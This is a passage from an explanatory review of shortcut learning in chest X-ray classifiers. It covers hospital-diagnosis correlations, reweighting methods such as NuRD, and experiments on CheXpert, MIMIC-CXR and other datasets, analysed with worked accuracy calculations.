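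The formula can also be solved for a and b, given scores at two known strengths. Puli, Zhang and colleagues resampled the Waterbirds photographs so that 90% of each kind of bird appeared against its usual background in the training data, and 10% in the test set. Standard training scored 91% on held-out training data and 66% on the test set. Solving 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.91 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.66 gives an accuracy of about 94% on birds against their usual background and 63% on the others. The network relied a good deal on the background, but unlike the network trained on coloured digits, it had also learned something about the birds.

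The AUC does not follow a straight line, because it compares pairs of images. Write AUC(s, t) for the probability that a pneumonia image from hospital s scores higher than an image without pneumonia from hospital t. Then

AUC(ρ') = ρ'² AUC(A, B) + ρ'(1 − ρ')[AUC(A, A) + AUC(B, B)] + (1 − ρ')² AUC(B, A)

The middle terms compare patients within one hospital. These within-hospital AUCs are worth reporting separately because they measure how well a model ranks patients when it cannot use differences between hospitals.

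### What each test set measures

A reversed test set consists mostly of conflicting images. At ρ = 0.9 its accuracy is 0.1*a* + 0.9*b*, so it is sensitive to shortcuts. This accuracy does not predict how a model will do in practice, because few hospitals will have exactly the opposite link between scanner and disease. The set also contains few aligned images. The reversed Waterbirds set had 400 photographs, but only about 40 showed a bird against its usual background, too few for a precise estimate of *a*.

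On a balanced test set, hospital and diagnosis are independent, and accuracy is (a + b)/2. A model that guesses from the hospital alone scores 50%, so a higher score requires some information about the disease. But a model with a = 100% and b = 60% still relies partly on the hospital, and it scores 80%, the same as a model that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of image.

Müller and Berens tested models on balanced and reversed sets, as well as CheXpert's original one. With standard training, the AUC for pleural effusion was 79% on the original set, 79% on the balanced set and 46% on the reversed set, where 50% is chance. When they evened out the four cells during training by repeating images from the small ones, the figures were 88%, 88% and 84%. The results on the balanced set showed that standard training had produced a worse model, but only those on the reversed set revealed that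 the model depended on the patient's sex. The original set didn't expose this dependence, presumably because sex and effusion are only weakly linked in the unaltered data. An "original" test set therefore doesn't necessarily keep the training correlation.

An external test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training data. The accuracy formula does not apply to it, because z takes a value absent from the training data, and the new images may resemble those from A, those from B or neither. External testing comes closest to measuring how a model will do at the next hospital, but it gives only weak evidence for or against a shortcut. A low score can have other causes, as explained earlier, and a high AUC does not rule a shortcut out. If every image from the new hospital carries roughly the same hospital signal, the signal will shift all the scores together and leave their order almost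 unchanged. That shift could still greatly reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold.

### Restoring independence with weights

A developer who knows which hospital each image came from can remove the correlation without discarding data, by giving each image the weight

w = p(y) / p(y | z)

in the training loss. The proof takes one line. The training distribution can also be written p(z) × p(y | z) × p(x | y, z), and multiplying it by w replaces p(y | z) with p(y):

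w × p(y, z, x) = p(y) × p(z) × p(x | y, z)

Label and hospital are now independent, and the images within each cell are as before. Puli and colleagues call the result the "nuisance-randomized distribution".

At ρ = 0.9, an aligned image gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a conflicting image gets 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. In the dataset of 10,000, the 4,500 images in each aligned cell count as 2,500, and so do the 500 in each conflicting cell. Reweighting fails at ρ = 1 because the conflicting cells contain no images to weight.

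Half of the weighted loss now depends on only 1,000 images, so the weighted average varies more from sample to sample. The usual measure of this added variance is the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which is the number of equally weighted images that would give an average with the same variance, provided the loss varies equally in all cells. For these weights it equals 4ρ(1 − ρ)n, so the 10,000 images are equivalent to 3,600 equally weighted images at ρ = 0.9, 1,900 at 0.95 and about 400 at 0.99.

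The alternative is to shrink every cell to the size of the smallest, which leaves 2,000 images at ρ = 0.9. This gives a smaller effective sample size than weighting, but Puli, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it produces models more robust to spurious correlations. This is probably because a large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, and once all the losses are close to zero, multiplying some of them by 5 makes little difference.

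Weights are harder to obtain when the nuisance is not a simple category. Puli, Zhang and colleagues used the border of the radiograph as the nuisance, so they had to train a network to estimate p(y | z) from the border pixels. If the network memorises the training data, it gives every image's true label a probability of 1. All the weights are then equal and the correlation remains. To avoid this, they divided the data into five parts and calculated the weights for each part with a network trained on the other four. Overconfident estimates can also distort the weights. For example, an estimate of 0.02 where the true probability is 0.1 turns a weight of 5 into one of 25.

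Even perfect weights do not guarantee that a model will ignore the hospital. Some features depend on both the disease and the hospital, as when the disease and the scanner both affect the brightness of the lungs. Such a feature helps to predict the label even when label and hospital are independent, but the best way to use it changes with the correlation. Puli, Zhang and colleagues construct an example with two such features in which a model fitted to the independent data does worse, on some members of the family, than one that ignores both features. Their method, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), therefore adds a second step after the weighting, which penalises any remaining dependence on the nuisance (here, the hospital).

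### Choosing a model on correlated validation data

Developers try several settings during training and save the network at several stages. They usually keep the version that does best on the validation set, so the correlation in that set influences which model they choose.

The three rules in the earlier table can serve as candidate models. On a validation set with a correlation strength of 0.9, they are equally accurate. At 0.95, the hospital rule is the most accurate at 95%, followed by the rule that requires both features at 92.5% and the disease rule at 90%. At 0.7, the order reverses, with the disease rule at 90%, the combined rule at 80% and the hospital rule at 70%. To favour the right model, the validation set needs a weaker correlation than the training data, but it does not have to be balanced.

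Puli, Joshi and colleagues use their two-feature case to prove that no algorithm can solve this problem in general from images and labels alone. When both features match the label 90% of the time, the data do not show which one is the disease, and more data with the same correlation would not help. Whatever rule the algorithm learns, there is a family in which that rule does no better than chance on some test set, even though another rule is 90% accurate on every member. The developer has to add some knowledge, such as the hospital each image came from or a second dataset with a different correlation.

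Researchers differ in how much of this knowledge they allow in validation. Müller and Berens selected models by their loss on validation data split off from the correlated training set, which may have favoured models that used the patient's sex. In *SpurBreast*, a dataset of breast MRI scans, Won et al. (2025) warn that a model can score well in training and validation by exploiting a spurious correlation, then do much worse on test data without it. Fay et al. also keep the training correlation in their validation set, but they use that set as a baseline. A model that does equally well on it and on the reversed test set has avoided the shortcut. Nadir and colleagues chose an intermediate correlation of 0.7 for validation in their toy dataset, compared with 0.95 in training.

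Puli, Zhang and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data and weighted it to make label and nuisance independent. This requires no new images, but weighting reduces precision here too, so 2,000 validation images at ρ = 0.9 give only as much precision as 720 unweighted ones. Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with extra weight on the images it first got wrong, requires more from its validation data. In the Waterbirds experiments that Puli, Joshi and colleagues repeated, it had a validation set in which bird and background were already independent, and it used the background labels to select the model with the best worst-group accuracy. NuRD had only validation photographs that carried the training correlation. The two methods' scores therefore cannot be ranked against each other, because part of any difference could come from the validation data.

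## Experiments that vary the strength step by step

Training a model on one correlated dataset can show that it takes a shortcut, but not how strong the correlation has to be before it does. To measure this, researchers train the same kind of network several times on datasets that differ only in how strongly hospital and diagnosis are correlated. Zech and colleagues used five training sets, and Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022) used eleven in *Demonstrating the Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-Ray Image-Based Diagnostics*.

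### Five cohorts from Mount Sinai and the NIH

Zech and colleagues assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. Only the distribution of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. In the "mild" cohorts, 9% of patients at one hospital and 1% at the other had pneumonia, while in the "severe" cohorts the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. In the unaltered collections, pneumonia is about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, a ratio between the mild cohorts' 9 and the severe cohorts' 99.

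The team trained a DenseNet-121 on each cohort. They tested each model internally, on new patients with the same imbalance, and externally, on the 3,807 images from Indiana.

| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC (95% interval) | External AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
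| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The fourth column is a calculation from the cohort design. It gives the AUC of a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every patient at the hospital with more pneumonia above every patient at the other. If that hospital has a share s of all the sick patients and a share t of all the healthy ones, then

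AUC = (1 + s − t) / 2

In the severe cohorts, the hospital has 990 of the 1,000 sick patients and 9,010 of the 19,000 healthy ones, so the AUC is (1 + 0.990 − 0.474) / 2 ≈ 0.76. When the two classes are equally common, this AUC equals the correlation strength ρ. By this measure, the severe cohorts are comparable to a benchmark with ρ = 0.76, and the mild ones to a benchmark with ρ = 0.71.

All four models trained on imbalanced cohorts beat the hospital rule, by 0.09 to 0.15, so they must have used something besides the hospital. They also did better internally than the balanced model. The hospital can account for most of that gain. Suppose a model ranks every image from the high-rate hospital above every image from the other, and ranks patients within a hospital with an AUC of w. Its overall AUC is then the share of pairs in which the sick patient is at the high-rate hospital and the healthy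 one at the other, plus w times the share of pairs from a single hospital:

severe cohorts: AUC = 0.521 + 0.475w
mild cohorts: AUC = 0.469 + 0.483w

Solving for w gives 0.80 and 0.81 for the two Mount Sinai cohorts and 0.69 and 0.70 for the two NIH cohorts. These values are plausible because models that Zech and colleagues trained and tested at a single hospital reached 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH. The internal scores are therefore roughly consistent with networks that still detected pneumonia moderately well and used the hospital as an additional cue. The calculation also suggests that the Mount Sinai cohorts scored higher than the NIH cohorts because nearly all their sick patients came from the hospital where pneumonia was easier to rank. It doesn't prove that the models separated the hospitals completely, since weaker separation with slightly better detection would produce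 the same AUC.

### What the Indiana scores can show

The external scores fall as the imbalance grows in either direction, but the evidence is much weaker. Only 39 of the Indiana images show pneumonia, so the intervals are wide, and the interval for the severe Mount Sinai cohort overlaps a good deal with the one for the balanced cohort. Zech and colleagues report P values that compare each model's internal score with its own external score, or one internal score with another, but none that test whether an imbalanced model did worse in Indiana than the balanced one.

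The order of the five scores offers some support for an effect of imbalance. If imbalance had no effect and all orders were equally likely, the scores would peak at the balanced cohort and decline steadily on both sides in 6 of the 120 possible orders, or one time in twenty.

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the same study, also reports results at a threshold chosen for each model to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases, which in Indiana meant 38 of the 39. At that threshold, every model wrongly flagged more than 80% of the healthy images, and the balanced model flagged 95%. Balancing the hospitals did not produce a usable screening tool, but comparisons between the models are very noisy because each threshold depends on the one or two lowest-scoring pneumonia cases.

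One result complicates the claim that imbalance harms performance at other hospitals. A model trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH data, with their natural 28-fold difference in prevalence, reached an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 for a model trained only on Mount Sinai data and 0.725 for one trained only on NIH data. The combined model also ranked patients within each hospital about as well as the single-hospital models did, with AUCs of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It clearly benefited from using the hospital as a cue on the pooled test set, where its AUC was 0.931, but the extra training data seem to have made up for any damage in Indiana. The five cohorts avoid this complication because they are all the same size.

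### Eleven mixes of ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert

Gautam and colleagues covered the whole range of correlation strengths. They took 1,099 training images with pneumonia and 1,099 without from each of two datasets, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. The ChestX-ray14 images without pneumonia came from its 13 other categories, so many of them may show a different disease. They then built eleven training sets from this pool, each with 1,099 images per class. ChestX-ray14's share of the pneumonia images rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, while its share of the images without pneumonia fell from 100% to 0%. A 60–40 mix therefore has ρ = 0.6, and both ends have ρ = 1, with opposite pairings of dataset and diagnosis.

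Each of the eleven models was tested on the same three test sets. In the first, all the pneumonia images came from ChestX-ray14 and all the others from CheXpert. The second reversed this pairing, and the third was balanced.

The models at the two extremes behaved like pure hospital detectors, with accuracy of almost 100% on one of the paired sets, close to 0% on the other and 50% on the balanced set. Towards the middle, the accuracies on the two paired sets moved closer together, and accuracy on the balanced set rose to a peak of 63.89% for the model trained on the 50–50 mix. The team then repeated the experiment with an easier task, telling images labelled "No Finding" from all others. Accuracy on the balanced set again peaked at the 50–50 mix, at 73.01%, and imbalance had a milder effect. Even so, Gautam and colleagues saw signs of hospital recognition in every mix except the balanced one.

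These percentages probably rest on very few images. The team tested on CheXpert's official validation set for that hospital. According to *SHAMSUL* (2023), this set contains 234 images from 200 patients, and *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) reports that only eight show pneumonia. Unless Gautam and colleagues added images from elsewhere, each of those eight changes the accuracy on CheXpert pneumonia by 12.5 percentage points.

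The paper does not give the size of the balanced test set, but an accuracy of 63.89% requires at least 36 images, with 23 classified correctly. With 36 images, the 95% interval would run from about 48% to 78%, which includes chance. A set of 288 images with 184 correct would give the same accuracy and a much narrower interval, about 58% to 69%, but it would need 72 pneumonia images from CheXpert.

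The near-total reversal at the ends of the range is too large to be an accident of sampling, but differences between neighbouring mixes could be due to chance. Gautam and colleagues trained one model per mix, so their curves do not show how much the results would vary between training runs of the same network. They also selected each model on validation data that had the same correlation between hospital and diagnosis as the training data, which can favour models that use the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

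### Which parts of the image the prototypes matched

Gautam and colleagues chose ProtoPNet, a network whose decisions can be partly explained. It compares patches of an image with prototypes (here ten per class), each of which is a patch from a training image. The more closely an image matches the prototypes of a class, the higher its score for that class. A method called Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) then traces each match back through the layers to the pixels that produced it.

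In the model with 90% of its pneumonia images from ChestX-ray14, one prototype for "no pneumonia" responded to several kinds of burnt-in text on CheXpert images. This would be expected of a shortcut, because most of the images without pneumonia in that mix came from CheXpert. When the researchers overlaid the maps of all prototypes for each class, text already stood out at a 60–40 mix, whereas the balanced model's maps highlighted the centre of the image.

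The maps are good evidence that the prototypes matched text, but they do not establish Gautam and colleagues' suggestion that, for the most imbalanced mixes, the models recognised the hospital by text alone. A heatmap can show a letter in the corner more clearly than a difference in contrast across the whole image, and Dack and Dai's networks identified the source of radiographs without any text. Matching small patches may also make ProtoPNet unusually sensitive to lettering. Covering the text and measuring whether accuracy on the three test sets changes would test the suggestion directly.

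Balancing the hospitals did not remove every shortcut either. In the balanced model, one of the prototypes for "no pneumonia" responded to a chest tube. The team attributes this to patients with a pneumothorax, who often have such tubes and whose images count as "no pneumonia" in this task. A model that relies on this link may mistake the absence of a tube for a sign of pneumonia.

### Gradual change or a threshold

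How suddenly a model starts to rely on the hospital depends partly on how one measures that reliance. Suppose a model has two clues, a sign of disease that is right with probability q and the hospital, which matches the label with probability ρ. When the clues disagree, the best decision is to follow the more reliable one, so the model should ignore the hospital while ρ is below q and follow it completely once ρ is higher. With q = 0.64, the balanced accuracy for pneumonia, the switch would come between the 60–40 and 70–30 mixes.

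In a real radiograph, the evidence of disease varies in strength, which smooths out the switch. A simple model of this assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in sick and healthy patients, and that the network always recognises the hospital. The best decision then adds the log-odds from the lungs to the log-odds from the hospital, h = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)). The accuracies on aligned and conflicting images are

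a = Φ(d/2 + h/d) and b = Φ(d/2 − h/d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d measures how well the evidence separates the sick from the healthy. Setting d so that the accuracy at ρ = 0.5 matches the best balanced accuracies of Gautam and colleagues gives these predictions:

| Training mix | Pneumonia, aligned | Pneumonia, conflicting | Any abnormality, aligned | Any abnormality, conflicting |
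|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 64% | 64% | 73% | 73% |
| 60–40 | 82% | 41% | 83% | 61% |
| 70–30 | 94% | 20% | 90% | 47% |
| 80–20 | 99% | 6% | 96% | 30% |
| 90–10 | 100% | 0% | 99% | 12% |

The weight on the hospital grows smoothly from zero, with no threshold, yet for pneumonia the decisions depend almost entirely on the hospital by the 80–20 mix. This reproduces the main features of the experiment: an effect at slight imbalance, almost complete reversal at the ends, and a milder effect for the easier task. A perfectly rational use of the training data would therefore produce much the same curves, even if neural networks had no special tendency to prefer shortcuts.

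The calculation puts the accuracy for pneumonia on the balanced test set at 62% for a 60–40 mix, only two points below the peak. This may not fit the significant decrease that Gautam and colleagues describe at even a slight imbalance. If that decrease is real, their networks relied on the hospital more than the training data justified. With so few test images, it could also be noise.

The table also shows how a model can still detect disease when its accuracy on conflicting images is close to 0%. In this calculation, the evidence from the lungs is the same in every row, but the hospital shifts the scores so far that nearly all conflicting images fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The ranking of patients within each hospital stays the same. Gautam and colleagues conclude that their most imbalanced models detect the hospital "instead of" pneumonia, but accuracy alone cannot establish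 that. Within-hospital AUCs could, and the Mount Sinai and NIH results suggest that models keep some ability to detect disease under a strong imbalance.

A network can learn to tell hospitals apart without any correlation between hospital and diagnosis. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained disease classifiers on one or two of four public datasets, then fitted a simple classifier to their internal activations. It distinguished the hospitals almost perfectly in every case, even for networks trained at a single hospital, where the hospital could not help predict the diagnosis. Disease models thus seem to encode the hospital at any correlation strength ρ, while how much they use it changes with ρ.

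### Why harder diagnoses suffer more

When a network can learn less from the lungs, a weaker correlation between hospital and diagnosis is enough to make it rely more on the hospital than on the lungs. Pneumonia is a hard case because it is a clinical diagnosis, which a radiograph can support but not confirm. Irvin and colleagues included it as a label in CheXpert for images that suggested infection as the primary diagnosis.

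Other experiments show the same pattern. Müller and Berens varied the correlation strength ρ and compared methods for suppressing shortcuts with standard training. On handwritten digits, the methods brought no substantial gain up to ρ = 0.85, and on retinal scans, gains emerged only at around 0.90 to 0.93. Both tasks are easy for neural networks. On the harder task of detecting pleural effusion, with the patient's sex as the nuisance, several methods already helped at 0.70 to 0.85.

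Compton and colleagues observed this effect in hospital data with natural differences in prevalence. They trained models to detect nine conditions at one hospital, added data from a second, and measured worst-group accuracy across both. Accuracy fell in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test set included the hospital that supplied the added data. For most conditions, the drop was larger when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. Adding the second hospital's data almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but usually hurt with pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varied widely between hospitals. They suggest that cardiomegaly is easier to recognise, so a model gains less from using the hospital as a cue, but note that differences in labelling could also be responsible.

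This comparison isolates the effect of the shortcut less well than the two controlled designs. Adding a hospital with little pneumonia also lowers the overall prevalence, which lowers the predicted probabilities for all patients and makes a model miss more cases whether or not it uses a shortcut. Still, there is good evidence that the shortcut contributed. In 37 of the 47 comparisons, accuracy rose on images where guessing the diagnosis from the hospital alone would be correct and fell on images where that guess would be wrong.

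The effect also depends on how easily a network can recognise the nuisance in an image. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks on data in which a patient attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. When the attribute was hard to recognise, as with marital status or type of insurance, the networks still did better than chance once the correlation was gone. Networks can easily recognise the hospital, so they are not protected in this way when it correlates with the diagnosis.

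Gautam and colleagues recommend that developers balance the labels across hospitals when they combine datasets. Compton and colleagues tested this by discarding images without the disease from the hospital where it was rarer, until the prevalence matched. In the 47 comparisons where adding data from a second hospital had hurt performance, balancing beat the unbalanced mix 45 times, but only 33 of those balanced models also beat the model trained on one hospital. In the 61 comparisons where the added data had helped, balancing hurt performance 26 times, probably because it discarded useful images. Balancing helped more consistently when the team held the size of the training set fixed.

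## The CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR benchmark with a reversed test set

Varying the correlation step by step shows how a network comes to rely on the hospital. To compare remedies, however, researchers need one fixed dataset on which standard training fails badly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues built one by mixing CheXpert with MIMIC-CXR.

### The images in each cell

In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images come from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy images from CheXpert, so ρ = 0.9, with Boston paired with pneumonia. The test set turns this round: 90% of its pneumonia images come from CheXpert and 90% of its healthy images from MIMIC-CXR. Half the images in each set show pneumonia. The totals are 12,446 training images and 400 test images, from which the size of each cell follows:

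| | Training | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, MIMIC-CXR | 5,601 | 20 |
| Pneumonia, CheXpert | 622 | 180 |
| Healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 622 | 180 |
| Healthy, CheXpert | 5,601 | 20 |
| **Total** | 12,446 | 400 |

The team held back a fifth of the 12,446 images for validation, leaving roughly 9,960 for training. This fits the appendix, which gives ten batches of 1,000 images for each pass through the data. Only about 1,000 of the training images were conflicting images.

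Two processing steps affect what a network can learn. The team shrank every radiograph to 32 by 32 pixels, about a fiftieth as many pixels as Zech and colleagues used. They also removed MIMIC-CXR images whose borders were entirely white or entirely black, to help a method that generates new radiographs. The paper describes this filter only for MIMIC-CXR. If CheXpert also contains such images, a plain border now identifies a radiograph as Stanford's.

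### The border in place of the hospital name

Whoever builds the dataset knows which hospital each image came from. NuRD, the method that Puli, Zhang and colleagues wanted to test, gets the image's four-pixel-wide border instead of the hospital label. The border contains 448 of the 1,024 pixels, or 44%.

If the hospital name were the nuisance, NuRD's weights would remove only the correlation between hospital and diagnosis. There are also clues to the diagnosis within each hospital, such as the different scanners its departments use, and neither public dataset records all of these clues. The image border may contain traces of them.

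Puli, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the border contains no signs of pneumonia, because the lungs lie in the centre. Anything in the border that predicts pneumonia must then be a spurious clue, even if no one has identified it. They train the network that estimates the weights on borders only, and the final classifier on whole images.

Cutting off the border, though simpler, does not work. Standard training on the central 24 by 24 pixels reached 39% on the reversed test set, against 37% for the whole image. This agrees with Dack and Dai's finding that the hospital can be identified from the lungs alone. The border is useful as a measurement of how the image was made. A contrast setting changes both the border and the lungs, so weights computed from the border can correct for it in both places, but they cannot correct for a trace of the hospital that appears only in the lungs.

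The assumption about the lungs could fail if a broad chest extends into the outer eighth of the image. The border network could then predict pneumonia partly from the disease itself, and the weights would suppress a real sign of illness along with the spurious ones. In these first experiments, the team varied the border width only for the Waterbirds photographs, where doubling it from 28 to 56 pixels lowered accuracy from 83% to 81%.

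### Accuracy on aligned and conflicting images

The first two columns below show the accuracy that Puli, Zhang and colleagues report on held-out training data and on the reversed test set, averaged over ten training runs. The other three columns are calculated from those two, and the first row adds a rule that uses only the hospital.

| | Held-out training data | Reversed test set | Aligned (a) | Conflicting (b) | Balanced |
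|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital rule | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Standard training | 89% | 37% | 96% | 31% | 63% |
| NuRD, generated images | 70% | 41% | 74% | 37% | 56% |
| NuRD, weighted images | 75% | 61% | 77% | 59% | 68% |

As with Waterbirds, scores at two known strengths give two equations, here for standard training:

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.89
0.1a + 0.9b = 0.37

The solution is a = 0.955 and b = 0.305.

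This step depends on the conditions given earlier for the straight-line formula. The most important is that the images in each cell come from the same distribution in both sets, as they would if the team drew both at random from one pool. The held-out score may be slightly too high because the team also used held-out images to choose between models.

For the weighted version of NuRD, the calculated accuracies of 77% and 59% average 68%. The paper reports the same accuracy on held-out data reweighted to make nuisance and label independent. This agreement supports the assumption because the published figure does not use the test set, so the two figures rest on partly different evidence. The exact match is partly luck, since the same calculation for Waterbirds gives 84%, while the paper's weighted estimate is 81%.

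The network with standard training was wrong on more than two thirds of the conflicting images, but it did considerably better on them than the hospital rule, so it must have learned something about the lungs. The bell-curve model used above for the eleven mixes of ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert roughly estimates how much. Values of 96% and 31% fit a network whose evidence from the lungs would rank patients within one hospital with an AUC of about 0.80. If such a network recognised every hospital and weighted both clues optimally for the training data, it would score about 90% on held-out data and 19% on the reversed set. The actual network scored 37% on the reversed set, so on this reading it relied on the hospital less than the training data justified. It had only three convolutional layers and may not always have recognised the hospital. As with the eleven mixes, the drop in score is not evidence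 of a special preference for shortcuts.

Weighting by the border cut the gap between aligned and conflicting images from 65 points to about 18. It raised accuracy on conflicting images by 29 points but lowered it on aligned ones by 19, so balanced accuracy rose by only 5. The 24-point gain on the reversed test set comes mostly from the classifier relying less on a misleading clue, rather than from better detection of pneumonia.

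The generative version of NuRD shows why a reversed test set of real radiographs is useful. It trains a network to produce radiographs from a diagnosis and a border, rather than weighting existing images, then pairs diagnoses with borders at random so that the border no longer predicts the label. The classifier trained on these radiographs was 90% accurate on held-out generated images, but its balanced accuracy on real images was about 56%, by the calculation above. Puli, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the generator may have made little use of the border, or that its images were too unlike real ones. They describe the classifier's 41% accuracy on the reversed test set as similar to guessing, but variation between runs (a standard error of 2 points) would not explain a score that far below 50%. The classifier evidently still relied on the hospital to some extent, which its accuracy on generated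 images did not reveal.

### How much the scores can support

The standard errors in the paper, 1 or 2 points on the reversed set, describe how much the results differ between training runs. They leave out the uncertainty from having only 400 test images. For an accuracy of 37% that uncertainty is

√(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 32% to 42%. For 61% the interval is about 56% to 66%. The advantage of weighting over standard training is far too large to be an accident of sampling, and the weighted model does beat chance. The 4-point advantage of the generative version over standard training is much less secure. The uncertainty carries over to the calculated values, with a standard error of about 2.7 points for accuracy on conflicting images and 1 point or less on aligned ones.

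Accuracy on conflicting images also averages two groups on which a model may perform differently, pneumonia patients at Stanford and healthy patients in Boston. A model that labeled nearly every image as pneumonia would do well on the first group and badly on the second. Without separate figures, the average shows only that worst-group accuracy is at most 31% for standard training and at most 59% for the weighted model.

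The low resolution probably makes models rely more on the hospital as a shortcut. Faint or small signs of pneumonia can vanish at 32 by 32 pixels, while the hospital remains easy to recognise, at least for a network as large as Dack and Dai's. A test at full resolution might therefore show a smaller drop in accuracy. Puli, Zhang and colleagues say that both standard training and NuRD are too inaccurate here for clinical use, and they suggest larger models, pretraining and more data as ways to improve.

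It is also unclear what score would count as good on the radiographs, because they have no reference model. According to the team, building one would require knowing every factor that links the label to any part of the image, including those inside each hospital. The other two datasets do have a reference score. For the coloured digits, the best possible accuracy without the colour is 75%, which NuRD reached. For Waterbirds, the team trained a reference model on photographs in which bird and background were independent. It scored 90% and NuRD scored 83%, closing 17 of the 24 points between standard training and the reference.

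That is a fair objection to calling any model an oracle, but a network trained on equal numbers from each cell would still have been informative. It would have shown roughly what a small network can learn about pneumonia from 32 by 32 pixels when the hospital doesn't predict the diagnosis. Without that result, only part of the shortfall can be explained. If the weighted model kept its balanced accuracy and lost its remaining gap, it would score 68% on the reversed set instead of 61%. These experiments can't show how much of the other 32 points is avoidable.

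The team trained all the X-ray models on data with a single correlation strength, so the benchmark does not show how strong the correlation must be before standard training begins to fail. They also tested the models at other strengths, and plotted a steep decline in accuracy for standard training as the correlation in the test data moved away from that in the training data. The calculated accuracies imply 63% for standard training at ρ' = 0.5, 50% at 0.3 and 37% at 0.1, compared with 68%, 65% and 61% for the weighted model.

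### The cardiomegaly version

In *Nuisances via Negativa*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, Puli, Joshi and colleagues kept the two hospitals and the 90% pairing but replaced pneumonia with cardiomegaly. Their reason was that pneumonia detection performed poorly even when the method knew the nuisance. (One sentence in the paper describes the 2021 dataset as a cardiomegaly task too, but it used pneumonia.)

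They changed much else at the same time:

| | Pneumonia version (2021) | Cardiomegaly version |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation images | 12,446 in total | 18,000 and 2,000 |
| Reversed test images | 400 | 1,000 |
| Image size | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Network | three convolutional layers | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet |
| Nuisance given to NuRD | border pixels | hospital name, or an altered image |
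| Standard training, reversed test | 37% | 65.3% |
| NuRD, reversed test | 61% | 81.7% with the hospital name |

With the same correlation strength, standard training now beats chance on the reversed set. This may be partly because an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) can be recognized by its size and shape, which makes it easier to see than pneumonia. Compton and colleagues also found that cardiomegaly suffered less from mixing hospitals. But the images also have 49 times as many pixels, the network is larger and pretrained, and there is more training data, any of which could account for part of the improvement.

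The paper gives no accuracy on held-out training data, so the accuracies on aligned and conflicting images cannot be calculated exactly. But if the classes are balanced as before and accuracy is at least as high on aligned images as on conflicting ones, then accuracy on conflicting images was between 61% and 65% for standard training and between 80% and 82% for NuRD with the hospital name. These ranges are narrow because nine tenths of the images in the reversed test set are conflicting. The test result barely constrains accuracy on aligned images, so it is unknown whether NuRD lost any accuracy on them.

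The most informative results come from versions of NuRD that were not given the hospital. Puli, Joshi and colleagues altered each radiograph to destroy the shape of the heart, which they call a "semantic corruption". They then trained a network to predict cardiomegaly from the altered images and computed the weights from its predictions. If the network still predicts the label when the heart is unrecognisable, it must be using something else, most likely the hospital.

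| What the weighting network received | Reversed test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hospital name | 81.7% |
| Outer 14 pixels on each side | 78.7% |
| Outer 28 pixels | 78.3% |
| Outer 42 pixels | 77.2% |
| Outer 56 pixels | 73.6% |
| Shuffled patches of 14 × 14 pixels | 77.0% |
| Image without its lowest frequencies | 76.0% |
| Randomly cropped image | 59.9% |
| No weighting (standard training) | 65.3% |

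A border 14 pixels wide covers less than a quarter of the image, yet it achieved 82% of the improvement that the hospital name did, so it evidently identifies the hospital well. The wider borders provide a test that the pneumonia experiments lacked. A 28-pixel border worked nearly as well as the narrowest one, though it takes up an eighth of the image on each side, the same share as the 4-pixel border of 2021. Accuracy fell clearly only when the mask shrank enough to expose part of the heart. The weighting network could then predict cardiomegaly from the heart itself, and the weights began to counteract the correct evidence.

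This makes it less likely that a poor choice of border caused the low pneumonia scores, although pneumonia can appear closer to the edge of the chest than the heart does. A more plausible cause is that pneumonia is hard to detect, especially since the team reports that detection remained poor even when the nuisance was known.

Shuffled patches and the filtered image preserve texture and fine detail but damage the outline of the heart. They worked almost as well as the border, which fits Dack and Dai's conclusion that texture is a strong clue to the hospital. Random cropping often leaves the heart intact, and the classifier performed worse with weights computed from cropped images than with standard training.

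The border was originally proposed because it might capture clues inside each hospital that the hospital name misses, but the name worked better in these results. This does not refute the argument for the border, because the test set reverses only the link between hospital and diagnosis, so removing clues within a hospital cannot raise a method's score. For example, if portable scanners are more common among patients with cardiomegaly in Boston, sampling within each cell preserves that link in the test set, and a model that uses it gains accuracy. A method that removed every spurious clue could therefore score lower on this benchmark than one that removed only the hospital.

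### What training data alone cannot settle

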